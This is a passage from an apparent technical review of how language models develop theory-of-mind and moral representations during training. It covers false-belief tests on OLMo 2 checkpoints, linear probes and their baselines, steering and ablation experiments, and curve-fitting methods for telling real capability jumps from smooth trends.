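Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared false-belief performance with grammar, measured with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 grammatical phenomena. They report that OLMo 2 passed 80% on grammar after seeing 0.05% of its training tokens but needed 12.5% to do better than chance on the false-belief test. They describe this as 25 times longer, but those percentages imply 250 times. The token counts in their appendix give a third ratio, about 12 times, for the 7-billion-parameter model, which needed 25 billion tokens for grammar and at least 300 billion for false belief.

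The most likely explanation is that 0.05% should be 0.5%. That would make the ratio 25 and put the grammar milestone at about 20 billion tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model, close to the figure in the appendix. In any case, grammar came first by a factor of more than ten.

The false-belief milestone is less impressive than it sounds because it is based on accuracy across all 192 passages, including true-belief ones, in which the character knows where the object is. The 7-billion-parameter model's overall score rose above chance because it did well on those. At the end of its main training stage, it got 84% of them right but only 30% of the false-belief passages. Kouwenhoven and colleagues report that its performance was erratic and that its false-belief accuracy fell during training.

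### Knowing what happened in the story

Grammar is a distant precursor at best. Rivière and colleagues looked for a closer one by testing situation modelling, the ability to keep track of the facts of a scene. They added four kinds of ending to the 192 passages, which for Sean's story would be:

- "At the start of the story, Sean put the book in the"
- "At the end of the story, the book was in the"
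- "The person who put the book in the box was"
- "The person who moved the book to the basket was"

OLMo 2 13B learned to complete the two sentences about location earlier and more accurately than it learned to predict beliefs. A fixed preference for one location can't explain this, because the two sentences have different answers. But the model might have copied phrases from the story, because the questions were deliberately worded like the story. The researchers therefore tried more uniform wording and got similar results, but only at the final checkpoint. This makes it more likely that the finished model really tracks locations, but doesn't confirm when it learned to.

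On the questions about people, the model correctly named Anna as the person who moved the book. But it also tended to name her as the person who first put it in the box, when that was Sean, and it had this bias throughout training. Its correct answers about who moved the book are therefore little evidence that it tracked who did what, because a model that always named the second character would do just as well.

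Rivière and colleagues also replaced Sean with Anna in the original endings. Anna moved the book, so she knows it is in the basket whether or not Sean saw her do it. But when the sentence began "Anna thinks", OLMo 2 13B gave more probability to the box, the book's original location. They estimated that "thinks" multiplied the odds of the box by about nine, and that Sean's absence multiplied them by about two and a half. The model seems to have responded to signs that somebody was mistaken without reliably linking the mistake to the right person.

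This is a serious problem for the idea that the model predicts Sean's behaviour by representing his belief. A test that asks only about Sean can't distinguish a model that represents his ignorance of the move from one that names the original location whenever a story is about a mistake. Asking about Anna can separate the two, and would be a useful addition to the true-belief control because it changes only the name in the last sentence.

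### From what people see to what they believe

False-belief reasoning also requires working out who saw what and what each person believes as a result. In *Perceptions to Beliefs*, Jung and colleagues tested the two separately using stories from ToMi. They first asked eight models to list the characters who perceived each event. Then they gave the models the correct lists and asked where a character would look for the object or where one character thought another would look.

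They conclude that the models hardly benefit from the correct lists. That is roughly true of false-belief scores alone. Combining them with the true-belief scores gives a more encouraging result:

| Model | Perceptions correctly identified | Sum minus 100, story only | Sum minus 100, with correct perceptions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 55 | 72 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 94% | 52 | 70 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 92% | 34 | 50 |
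| Llama-3 70B | 77% | 26 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 89% | 17 | 35 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41% | 3 | 26 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 84% | 2 | 20 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 58% | −18 | −5 |

Seven of the eight models improved by 14 to 23 points with information about who had seen what. Tracking perceptions therefore seems to be part of their difficulty, though clearly not all of it. Claude 3 Haiku identified 84% of perceptions correctly but showed almost no sensitivity to beliefs.

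The correlation between the models' abilities to track perceptions and to infer beliefs also depends on which score is used. Jung and colleagues found no significant correlation on either true-belief or false-belief stories. The first two columns of the table have a correlation of about 0.7, probably because the combined score removes each model's bias towards one location, but with only eight models this is suggestive at most.

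Llama-3 70B is the exception. It got 80% of false-belief questions right from the story alone, but 32% when it was also given lists of the correct perceptions. With the lists, its true-belief score rose from 45% to 81%, so they seem mainly to have changed which location it chose. The false-belief scores therefore may not mean that it has the full ability without one of its components. The lists were also in JSON, a data format used by programmers, which may have been a distraction.

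Jung and colleagues then deleted every sentence that the character hadn't perceived. The five models they tested got 97% to 99% of false-belief questions right, including Claude 3 Sonnet, which had scored only 38% with the correct lists. They attribute the difference to weak inhibitory control, meaning the models couldn't ignore information the character lacked. Psychologists have also linked inhibitory control to theory of mind in children. But deleting those sentences also removes the false belief from the story. Without the sentence in which Anna moves the book, a model can answer "box" just by reporting where the book is.

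Scores were much lower on FANToM, a set of conversations that people join and leave. GPT-4o identified 98% of perceptions in the false-belief conversations but passed only 1.7% of the full tests. These numbers aren't comparable, because the first is scored line by line while the second requires correct answers to five types of question. A model with a 44% chance of getting each type right would pass about 1.7% of the time if its errors were independent.

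All eight models had finished training, including post-training, so their results can't show which component develops first. Jung and colleagues recommend repeating the tests at different stages of training.

### The order in which children learn

Such a study could use a sequence from developmental psychology. In 2004, Henry Wellman and David Liu arranged several theory-of-mind tasks for young children by difficulty. Children usually understand first that people can want different things, then that they can believe different things, then that someone who hasn't looked inside a box doesn't know what it contains. Later they understand that people can hold false beliefs, and then that people can hide what they feel.

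No published study seems to have tested language models on the full scale. The closest substitute may be *ToMBench* (2024), which tests understanding of desires, the link between perception and knowledge, and several kinds of false belief. Giving its tasks to the OLMo 2 checkpoints would show whether a model learns them in roughly the same order as children, if every task had a control and the same chance-level accuracy.

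If models learned about desires before beliefs, as children do, that order would still have more than one explanation. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) describes Foster and Westra's proposal that children understand desires earlier because understanding beliefs requires metarepresentation (representing how someone else represents the world), while understanding desires doesn't. A model might learn about desires first for the same reason, or just because its training text contains more sentences about what people want. Researchers could compare these explanations by training small models on text that mentions desires and beliefs equally often.

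### Earlier is not the same as necessary

The OLMo 2 results suggest that grammar comes first, followed by the locations of objects and then some sensitivity to beliefs. This order doesn't show that each skill depends on the one before it, because easy skills generally come before hard ones even when the hard ones don't depend on them. For example, children usually learn to count before they learn to ride a bicycle, though riding doesn't require counting.

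The order in which skills seem to emerge can also depend on the tests. If researchers count one skill as learned at 80% accuracy, as with BLiMP, and another as soon as accuracy rises above chance, they are comparing different stages of development. Using the same standard for both would help, but a badly worded question could still make a skill seem to emerge late.

The order in which two skills appear is more useful for ruling out that one depends on the other than for proving it. If a model reliably predicts what Sean believes before it can say who put the book in the box, the first skill can't depend on the second, unless the test failed to detect the second. OLMo 2 13B comes close to this case, because it was better at predicting the first character's beliefs than at naming him as the person who placed the object. Either it can predict those beliefs without identifying who did what, or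 the question about who placed the object underestimates its ability to identify him.

To show that one skill depends on another, researchers have to change the supposed prerequisite and see whether the other skill changes too. For example, to test whether sensitivity to beliefs depends on tracking who saw what, they could take a checkpoint of OLMo 2 13B from before its false-belief accuracy rises and make three copies. They would briefly train the first copy on stories that ask who witnessed an event, without mentioning what anyone thinks or where anyone will look. The second copy would get the same amount of training on similar stories about something irrelevant, such as the colours of objects, and the third would get no extra training. All three would then continue training on the same ordinary text.

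If difficulty tracking who saw what limits the model, *D* should rise earlier in the first copy than in the second, with both endings and in several runs. If *D* rises at the same time in both copies, this skill probably isn't what limits the model, even if it normally develops before *D* rises. The third copy would show whether extra training of any kind makes a difference.

Such a result would show that the component helps, but not that it is necessary. To test that, researchers could try to remove the component by training another copy of the model to give wrong answers about who witnessed events, then check whether *D* falls while grammar and the tracking of locations remain intact. If everything gets worse, the training has probably damaged the model in general.

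The same approach could test whether models learn a stereotype from familiar stories. Kouwenhoven and colleagues propose training a model on text that excludes the standard false-belief format. If the model still becomes sensitive to beliefs, and doesn't just name the original location after "thinks" regardless of what the character saw, then the stereotype doesn't produce the ability. However, retraining changes many skills at once, and altering one piece of information inside a trained model can be much more selective.

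## Looking for precursors inside the model

Researchers have to find a piece of information inside a model before they can alter it, and they usually do this with a probe. But a probe can be accurate for reasons unrelated to the ability being studied, so its accuracy means little without the right baselines.

### How probing works

To test whether a model represents an act as wrong, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses 240 pairs of sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". The sentences in each pair have the same wording except that one describes a morally loaded act and the other a neutral one.

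The model reads each sentence with its parameters fixed. At every layer (one of the stages through which a model processes text), the researcher records the activations and averages them over the words. In OLMo 2 1B, this gives a list *h* of 2,048 numbers for each sentence. The probe then calculates

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

and labels the sentence as morally loaded if *s* is positive. Training the probe means finding weights *w* and a constant *b* that sort four fifths of the pairs correctly. The remaining fifth is the test.

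Testing on unseen pairs is essential because the probe has 2,049 adjustable numbers and only 384 training sentences. It could therefore sort those sentences almost perfectly even if their labels were random.

Even accuracy on unseen pairs has to be compared with a baseline. One baseline is the same network before training. On the moral pairs, probes on this untrained network averaged 59%, above the 50% expected by chance, probably because even random parameters turn different words into different activations, and some words recur across pairs. A second baseline is a classifier that uses only which words a sentence contains, not their order. It got 86% of the moral pairs right without a language model. A third is a probe retrained on shuffled labels, whose accuracy should fall to chance.

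### Moral words and moral context

Reblitz-Richardson probed 37 checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, one every 1,000 steps from the start of training to step 36,000 (about 76 billion tokens). He compared the moral pairs with three other sets and recorded when average accuracy across the model's 16 layers first reached 70%.

| What the probe has to distinguish | Example | Word counts alone | First checkpoint at 70% | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
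|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Morally loaded and neutral words | betrayed / greeted | 86% | 1,000 | 96% |
| Positive and negative adjectives | excellent / terrible food | 80% | 2,000 | 98% |
| Moral meaning that depends on context | lied to protect / humiliate her brother | 63% | 5,000 | 77% |
| Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences | handed the finished / handed finished the report | 59% | 6,000 | 77% |

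The model appears to learn moral vocabulary first, then moral context, then grammar, but this is also exactly the order of how easily word counts alone can separate the sentences. When single words reveal the answer, a probe needs very little information from the model to reach 70%. On the moral pairs, the probe averaged 76% at step 1,000, which is worse than counting words. As Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges, we therefore can't tell from the dates whether they reflect the development of moral representations or the difficulty of the datasets.

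The figure of 5,000 steps is also less exact than it looks. It comes from averaging four repetitions with different training and test pairs, which reached 70% at steps 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000. In two of the repetitions, moral context came after grammar.

A transfer test provides better evidence that the model combines words into a moral meaning. The context-dependent set has 50 pairs for each of four constructions, in which the moral difference comes from an act's motive, its target, its consequence, or the roles of the people involved. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on three constructions and tested it on the fourth. Learning that "protect" goes with one label and "humiliate" with the other helps little when the test pairs contrast an innocent prisoner with a guilty one.

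On the finished model, the probe got 84.8% right on unseen constructions, while word counts got 59.8%. The probe had scored 85.8% on unseen pairs from familiar constructions, only one percentage point higher. This comparison is stronger evidence than the order of onsets because both methods were tested on the same task, where memorised words are nearly useless, and because the result doesn't depend on the choice of pass mark.

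The same test shows when this information becomes available. Accuracy on unseen constructions rose from 55% at step 0 to 67% at step 2,000 and 78% at step 5,000, then levelled off at about 82% around step 9,000. It passed 70% by step 3,000, so measuring the same property differently moves its apparent onset by 2,000 steps.

The probe might still transfer by detecting pleasant words, which wouldn't show that the model had combined them with the rest of the sentence. A word counter treats "protect" and "safe" as unrelated, but a language model probably represents them similarly. Some pairs count against this explanation. "Hungry" is a less pleasant word than "wealthy", yet giving the last loaf to the hungry stranger is the moral version, and the probe got at least 80% on every construction. A stricter test would use each word equally often in moral and immoral sentences, for example by contrasting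 someone who lies to protect a victim with someone who lies to protect the attacker. Having other people check the labels would also help, because in one of the "moral" sentences a judge accepts a gift to free an innocent prisoner, which many readers would call taking a bribe.

### Sudden rises and hidden changes

Probe accuracy on the moral words rose from 59% at step 0 to 73% at step 1,000 and 94% at step 4,000. Reblitz-Richardson describes the rise as step-like at this resolution but doesn't claim a true discontinuity. He is right not to, because neighbouring checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart and accuracy kept rising after the first interval. Pythia's closely spaced early checkpoints would better show what happens at the very start of training.

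Probe accuracy also depends on a pass mark, *s* = 0. Because *s* is a log-odds score, researchers could plot the average difference in *s* between the two sentences in each pair and see whether it also jumps.

Accuracy also has a ceiling. From step 4,000 onwards it stayed near 95%, so it could hardly register any further development. Reblitz-Richardson therefore measured how much random noise the activations could tolerate before the probe failed:

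$$\sigma^* = \min\{\sigma : \text{accuracy on } h + \varepsilon < 60\%\}, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here *σ* is the size of the noise. A model can tolerate more of it if the two kinds of sentence are further apart, or if many of the 2,048 numbers carry the same information.

Two patterns in noise tolerance were mostly artefacts of activation size. Average tolerance fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, which made the representation look increasingly fragile long after accuracy had settled. Late layers also tolerated about seven times as much noise as early ones, but their activations were about eight times larger, so the same amount of noise disturbed them proportionally less. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled every layer's activations to the same average size, tolerance was 13.8 at step 4,000 and 15.0 at step 36,000, and the ratio between late and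 early layers stayed near two.

The corrected measure showed one difference that accuracy missed. Reblitz-Richardson further trained three copies of the step-1,000 checkpoint, one on fables and fairy tales, one on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on writing by Darwin. Probe accuracy ended at 74% or 75% for all three. Corrected noise tolerance was 1.37 for the copy trained on repeated statements, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two. The difference between the statements and the stories was only just statistically significant, so this is a promising use of the measure but not a firm result about moral training.

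### A false jump in the geometry of moral concerns

Moral foundations theory, developed by psychologists including Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham, holds that people's moral judgements draw on several distinct concerns. These are usually listed as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later. Someone might, for instance, condemn flag-burning as disloyal without thinking it harms anyone.

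A model could detect that a sentence is about morality without distinguishing these concerns. To find out, Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a separate probe for each of the six and compared the directions of their weights using cosine similarity:

$$\cos(w_1, w_2) = \frac{w_1 \cdot w_2}{\lVert w_1 \rVert \, \lVert w_2 \rVert}$$

A value near 1 means that two probes detect almost the same thing, while a value near 0 means that their directions have nothing in common. In the early checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, the average across all pairs of foundations rose from 0.06 at step 0 to 0.18 at step 1,000 and 0.34 at step 5,000, then fell slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000. The six directions therefore seem to come to share a component early in training, then slowly become less similar.

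In the finished model, the average was 0.26. When Reblitz-Richardson built probes in the same way for six non-moral distinctions, such as tense, topic and sentiment, the average was only 0.013. So contrasting distinctive sentences with neutral ones isn't enough to produce the common component, although that component may reflect emotion in general rather than morality.

An earlier version of the training analysis gave very different results because of a problem with the probes. Each probe starts from random weights, and Reblitz-Richardson had run the analysis in batches without fixing the seed, the number that determines those weights. The average similarity at different checkpoints clustered around two values, 0.38 and 0.28, with spikes at multiples of 5,000 steps. When he fixed the seed, the two clusters disappeared. A researcher could easily have mistaken them for a sign that the model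 was switching abruptly between two ways of organising moral concepts.

The artefact was hard to notice because the probes' accuracy looked normal throughout. Each probe had 2,049 parameters and only 64 training sentences, so many different directions could separate the sentences equally well, and the starting weights probably influenced which one it found. Fixing the seed makes the result repeatable but doesn't show how much it depends on that seed. It is safer to train probes from several seeds at every checkpoint and trust a jump only if it appears in all of them. Jumps that coincide with round numbers or with breaks in the analysis are especially suspect.

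Moral foundations theory also predicts that care, fairness and liberty form one group, and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. Reblitz-Richardson found no evidence of this in the 1- or 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models. But there are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three, so his test could not give a p-value below 0.10, however clear the grouping was.

He also probed 300 moral dilemmas, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to give a dying patient an unapproved painkiller, which sets care against authority. On average, 11.8% of a dilemma's direction lay within the space defined by its own two foundations, compared with 4.4% for unrelated foundations. The two foundations contributed about equally, which Reblitz-Richardson interprets as the model representing the conflict itself rather than a verdict. However, because the probes were trained only to distinguish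 dilemmas from neutral sentences, they show that the model represents what a dilemma is about, but not whether it has reached a verdict or how it weighs the two sides.

### Moral structure before and after post-training

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models acquire their moral distinctions only in post-training. They studied seven base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and their instruction-tuned versions.

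They averaged a model's activations for about 200 scenarios concerning one foundation and subtracted the average for scenarios about other foundations or ordinary social norms. This gave a direction for each of five foundations, excluding liberty. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all seven base models, posts about a foundation scored higher on its direction than other posts did. Some of the differences were small, but all met the criterion that a post about the foundation should outscore another post more than 55% of the time, where chance is 50%.

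Post-training affected these distinctions differently across model families. It made care more distinct in Llama 3.1 8B and sanctity more distinct in Mistral 7B, but it made all five foundations less distinct in Qwen2.5 7B. Part of the decline in Qwen may be a statistical effect, because Yu and colleagues measured the change at the layer where the base model had done best, and the best of many noisy measurements tends to be worse when repeated.

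The study provides good evidence that these distinctions come from pretraining but little evidence of when they first appear, because its smallest models are larger than the OLMo 2 model in which Reblitz-Richardson found separate moral directions. Of the seven models, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 showed the clearest distinctions, even though others were much larger, so there is no sign that the distinctions become steadily clearer with size in this range.

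### Probing for beliefs

A probe for theory of mind has to distinguish what a character believes from what is true. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) showed that a linear probe can read both from a model's activations. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) extended this to twelve Pythia and Llama 2 models of different sizes.

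In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in some versions but not in others. Each version is followed by a claim about what Noor thinks is in the pitcher. One probe was trained to detect whether the claim matched Noor's belief, and another to detect whether the belief it described matched the pitcher's actual contents.

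The reality probe reached 95% accuracy even in the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters. Noor's beliefs were much harder to decode, with accuracy of about 60% in Pythia 12B and 80% in Llama 2 13B. Those two models are nearly the same size, but Llama 2 was trained on almost seven times as much text. Within each family's base models, accuracy grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size, which looks gradual. However, Llama 2 comes in only three sizes, and the largest is more than five times the size of the next.

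The 95% result calls for caution, because a model with 70 million parameters can hardly follow a story well. The swap changes the contents of the pitcher whether or not Noor sees it, so the probe may only have matched the statement to the sentence that describes the swap. Bortoletto and colleagues also trained probes on shuffled labels. The accuracy of these probes fell to chance, which they take as evidence that the original probes did not rely on spurious patterns. But shuffling the labels also breaks the link between a shortcut and the right answer, so this control shows that a probe can't memorise arbitrary labels but doesn't rule out shortcuts in the stories. Word counts and an untrained model would be more informative baselines.

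Adding ten random tokens or a belief statement from another story to the prompt lowered the accuracy of the probe for Noor's beliefs but had little effect on the accuracy of the probe for reality.

Even so, the probes were much more accurate than the models' own answers. When Llama 2 13B chose between two answers, it was right on 52% of true-belief stories and 44% of false-belief ones, about the rate expected from guessing. The probe decoded the character's beliefs with about 80% accuracy. If no shortcut explains this, the model contained a precursor that its answers didn't reveal. The comparison favours the probe, though, because the probe learned from labelled examples and the model received none.

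### Whether the model uses the information

Kendiukhov explains that the information a probe decodes may play no part in the model's prediction. In his story, Sean leaves the room, so the model's activations will probably contain some trace of this. A probe can learn to detect that trace even if no later layer uses it.

Information may be easiest to decode in one layer but matter more to the model's output in another. In a rough exploratory test on Olmo 3 7B, Reblitz-Richardson decoded moral information best from a middle layer, but changes to the first layer had the largest effect on the output.

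Researchers have three common ways to intervene and find out whether a model uses the information:

| Intervention | What researchers do in Sean's story | What a changed answer shows | Useful control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Add the direction that stands for "Sean believes it is in the box" | This direction can influence the answer | Add a random direction of the same length |
| Patching | Copy activations from a version in which Sean watched the move | These activations carry enough information to change the answer | Copy them from a version in which his belief is the same |
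| Ablation | Remove the direction, or overwrite the activations | The model normally relies on them | Remove a random direction, and test unrelated skills |

Steering is the easiest method to use and to overinterpret. Yu and colleagues added each moral direction to a model's activations while it answered a questionnaire about moral foundations. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers shifted roughly in proportion to the amount added. This shows that the directions can affect what a model endorses. But the researchers had chosen the layer for each test partly by how regularly the answers responded, so the consistent results are less surprising.

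Steering can also improve belief attribution. Bortoletto and colleagues calculated the average difference in activations between right and wrong completions of a story, then added it to the models' activations while they answered questions about new stories. Llama 2 13B's accuracy rose from 52% to 85% on true-belief stories and from 44% to 88% on false-belief ones. Because accuracy rose on both, the direction can't simply have pushed the model towards one location. The "think vector" from the OLMo 2 experiments, by contrast, mostly improved one kind of story at the expense of the other. According to van Duijn and colleagues, the directions that Zhu and colleagues found with probes also changed performance on tasks the probes weren't trained on. These results make it more likely that models use belief information, but a direction derived from correct answers may also help a model choose the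 right option more generally.

Ablation can also damage much more than the ability under study. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for the parameters that most affect theory-of-mind scores. They estimated how much a small change to each parameter would lower those scores, then excluded parameters that also mattered for predicting ordinary text. Overwriting as few as 0.001% of a model's parameters, or about 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, lowered its theory-of-mind scores substantially, while overwriting random parameters did not.

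The change that lowered theory-of-mind scores also made models worse at copying a sequence of words, and made most of them worse on the general exam questions in MMLU. The parameters mainly affected how the models keep track of word positions, using a common method called rotary position encoding. In models without that method, Wu and colleagues found no set of parameters whose alteration clearly reduced theory-of-mind scores. The change therefore more likely disrupted the models' reading of the stories than damaged a small component for theory of mind. The study also covered only fully trained models, so the results can't show whether theory of mind appeared gradually or suddenly.

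### Swapping a belief

Steele, Wen and Han (2026) ran a more selective test in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. They gave models very short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", then asked either what colour Anna believes the cup is or what colour it really is. In other texts, the model had to infer the belief, for example from being told that Carol saw Anna paint the cup blue but didn't see Ben paint it red.

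The researchers searched the activations for a small set of directions that controlled the answer, using eight in one experiment. When they copied only this part of the activations from a text about a red cup into a text about a blue one, the answer changed from blue to red. Copying the same number of random directions had no effect. Directions that controlled stated beliefs also largely controlled inferred ones, which suggests that the model stores both in a similar way.

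The same directions changed answers about reality almost as readily as answers about belief. They seem to encode a colour without marking whether it is believed or real. A second set of directions, active where the question appears, determined whether the model reported the belief or the reality. Steele and colleagues found this in 7-billion-parameter models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo 2 families.

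An optimised search can find directions that control an answer even if the model doesn't normally use them. To check for this, Steele and colleagues removed the second set while the models processed ordinary texts, with no swapping, and found that the models did rely on it. This is much better evidence of use than a probe provides, but it concerns simple statements about colours, not predictions of where someone like Sean will look.

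Steele and colleagues also report that the ability to infer a belief from what a character saw "emerges sharply between 3B and 7B". Three models with 3 billion parameters failed their test, and three with 7 billion passed. But only Qwen had a model at both sizes, and its smaller model got 87% right, when guessing between the two colours would give 50%. It failed because its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on which character painted last. If the two orders were equally common, it scored close to 100% on the easier one and about 73% on the harder one. The smaller Qwen model therefore had a weaker form of the ability, so "emerges sharply" is misleading.

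The interventions could settle whether the mechanism itself appears abruptly, but Steele and colleagues ran them only on models with at least 7 billion parameters. Repeating them on the smaller Qwen2.5 models and on OLMo 2 checkpoints would show whether swapping the same kind of information changes some answers before a model passes the test. If the swap's effect grew steadily from one model to the next, the mechanism would be a gradual precursor. If, across several training runs, the swap had no effect at one checkpoint and nearly full effect at the next, that would be good evidence that the mechanism appears abruptly.

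## Testing whether a curve contains a jump

To establish that a curve contains a jump, researchers need to show more than a steep rise. A broken curve must fit the scores better than a smooth one, and the smaller models' scores must not have predicted the break. Repeated training runs matter for both tests, because a single lucky run can make a smooth trend look broken.

### Fitting smooth and broken curves

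The comparison should use a graded score such as *D*, because all-or-nothing scoring can make a smooth rise look abrupt. Let *s* be the score, *N* the number of parameters and *x* the logarithm of *N*. Four forms cover most claims about emergence:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Power law:}\quad & s = s_\infty - A N^{-\alpha} \\
\text{Logistic:}\quad & s = f + \frac{c - f}{1 + (N_0/N)^{h}} \\
\text{Elbow:}\quad & s = B + A\max(x - x^*, 0) \\
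\text{Step:}\quad & s = a + bx + J \cdot 1[x \geq x^*]
\end{aligned}
$$

The power law approaches a ceiling ever more slowly. The logistic curve rises in an S shape from a floor *f* to a ceiling *c*, and a large *h* makes it very steep. The other two curves, the elbow and the step, break at *x*\*. The score starts to improve at the elbow. The step is the only one of the four curves where the score itself is discontinuous, because it jumps by an amount *J*.

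A curve with more adjustable constants can always get closer to the points, so the comparison needs a penalty for them. A common choice is the Akaike information criterion, here with its correction for small samples:

$$\text{AIC}_c = -2\ln \hat{L} + 2m + \frac{2m(m+1)}{n-m-1}$$

Here *L̂* is the probability of the observed scores under the best-fitting version of the curve, *m* is the number of constants and *n* is the number of models. Lower is better. The correction makes sense only if *n* is greater than *m* + 1, which sets a bare minimum for each form:

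| Curve | Constants, including one for noise | Fewest models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Power law | 4 | 6 |
| Logistic | 5 | 7 |
| Elbow | 4 | 6 |
| Step | 5 | 7 |

A convincing test needs more sizes than this, including several close to the suspected break on each side. Among the families that Wei and colleagues list, Gopher and Chinchilla have only four sizes each, too few for any of the four curves. GPT-3 has eight and LaMDA has thirteen.

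Checkpoints are more plentiful than separately trained models, but neighbouring ones share nearly all their training, so 50 checkpoints from one run provide far less independent evidence than 50 separate models. When Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested every checkpoint from the main training stage of OLMo 2 7B, false-belief scores varied considerably from one to the next. Fitting a curve with a movable break to such noisy scores could easily produce a false jump. A reasonable target would be a few dozen checkpoints from each of several runs, closely spaced around the rise.

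Even with the penalty, the comparison is still biased toward broken curves, because researchers can place the break wherever it most improves the fit. A fairer check is to generate 1,000 artificial datasets from the fitted smooth curve, with realistic noise, and fit both curves to each. If the broken curve often fits better by as much as it did on the real data, the evidence for a break is weak.

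The most demanding test is to fit a smooth curve and a curve with a break to the smaller models only, then see which better predicts the larger models' results. If there is a real break within the fitted range, the curve that includes it should predict better. If the suspected break lies beyond that range, larger models doing much better than the smooth curve predicts would suggest a jump.

### Four OLMo 2 models

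The OLMo 2 scores on false-belief passages ending in "thinks" are a good example, because they look so much like emergence: 29%, 56%, 94% and 98%. Equal gains in percentage points mean different things near the middle and near the ceiling, so it helps to convert accuracy to log-odds. For a model that gets *k* of 48 passages right, the log-odds and their standard error are

$$\ln\frac{k}{48-k} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{1}{k}+\frac{1}{48-k}}$$

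These are the log-odds that the model gets a passage right, not the log-odds score, which compares two answers to one passage.

| Parameters | Correct out of 48 | Log-odds | Standard error | Rise per doubling of size |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1B | 14 | −0.89 | 0.32 | – |
| 7B | 27 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 13B | 45 | 2.71 | 0.60 | 2.75 |
| 32B | 47 | 3.85 | 1.01 | 0.88 |

The rise is steepest between 7 and 13 billion parameters, at nearly seven times the earlier rate. A straight line through the two smallest models predicts that the 13-billion-parameter model will get 65% right, with a 95% range of 46% to 80%, but it got 94%. Adding a step to a straight line fitted to all four models lowers the uncorrected AIC from 16.9 to 8.3, which looks like strong evidence for a jump.

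That calculation treats the 48 passages as independent, but they are twelve stories in four versions each. If the versions of a story always succeeded or failed together, there would be only twelve independent results per model and the standard errors would double. The predicted range would widen to 28–90%, and the straight line would do slightly better than the step (7.2 against 8.1). The actual dependence between versions is probably somewhere between these two extremes. Either way, the small-sample correction can't be calculated, because the step curve has four constants and there are only four models.

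A smooth curve can also fit these results almost perfectly:

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.29 + \frac{0.69}{1 + (7.6/N)^{5.1}}$$

With *N* in billions, this formula comes within half a percentage point of all four scores. It predicts that a model with 10 billion parameters would get 84% right, while the step curve predicts about 61% or 94%, depending on which side of 10 billion the step falls. The standard error for 48 passages would be about 5 points, so even adding that model might not show which curve is right. Testing several new sizes between 7 and 13 billion on many more stories probably would.

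The models also differ in more than size. Walsh and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter model on 28% more tokens than the 7-billion one, with twice the batch size and three times the peak learning rate (the size of the adjustments to its parameters). They scheduled both models' learning rates to fall gradually over 5 trillion tokens, but stopped the smaller model's main stage at 3.9 trillion. These accuracies come from the end of that stage, so the smaller model may have been further below the accuracy it could have reached. Plotting against compute instead of parameters lowers the steepest rise from 2.75 to 1.96 per doubling.

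A simpler index can miss the steep stretch altogether. Zhao and colleagues use two measures from BIG-Bench that divide the total rise, *I*, by a typical change between neighbouring models:

$$\text{linearity} = \frac{I}{\text{root mean square change}} \qquad \text{breakthroughness} = \frac{I}{\text{root median square change}}$$

With four models, a perfectly even rise scores 3 for both linearity and breakthroughness, while a single jump on an otherwise flat curve scores 1.7 for linearity and infinity for breakthroughness. The OLMo 2 accuracies score 2.6 for linearity and 2.5 for breakthroughness, which does not suggest a jump. But both measures are unreliable when model sizes are unevenly spaced, as they are here, because they count the sevenfold gap between the two smallest models the same as the twofold gap that follows.

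Accuracy on the matching true-belief passages fell sharply over the same interval, so even a confirmed jump here would not be a jump in theory of mind. Researchers should run the same tests on *D*.

### What repeated runs reveal

All of these methods assume that a second model of the same size would score about the same. Zhao and colleagues tested that assumption by training small networks to add long numbers. They varied the networks' width and depth separately and used 200 random seeds at each size. A seed determines a network's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. They trained the networks on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

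At many network sizes, the scores formed two clusters, one of networks that failed and one of networks that did well. The most common score jumped at a particular size, but the average score and the share of networks that got over 20% of the sums right rose more gradually. By picking seeds, Zhao and colleagues could get either a nearly straight scaling curve or a dramatic jump from the same experiment.

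The clusters remained when the researchers scored each answer by the model's loss on its worst digit, which changes continuously, so they weren't an artefact of requiring every digit to be right. Each network had either learned a general method or not, as expected under the abrupt-learning explanation, even though the chance of learning it grew gradually with size.

There was also a real threshold at a depth of three layers or a width of two attention heads, where some networks suddenly began to succeed. But most networks succeeded only at larger sizes, so a study with one run per size would probably have put the threshold too high.

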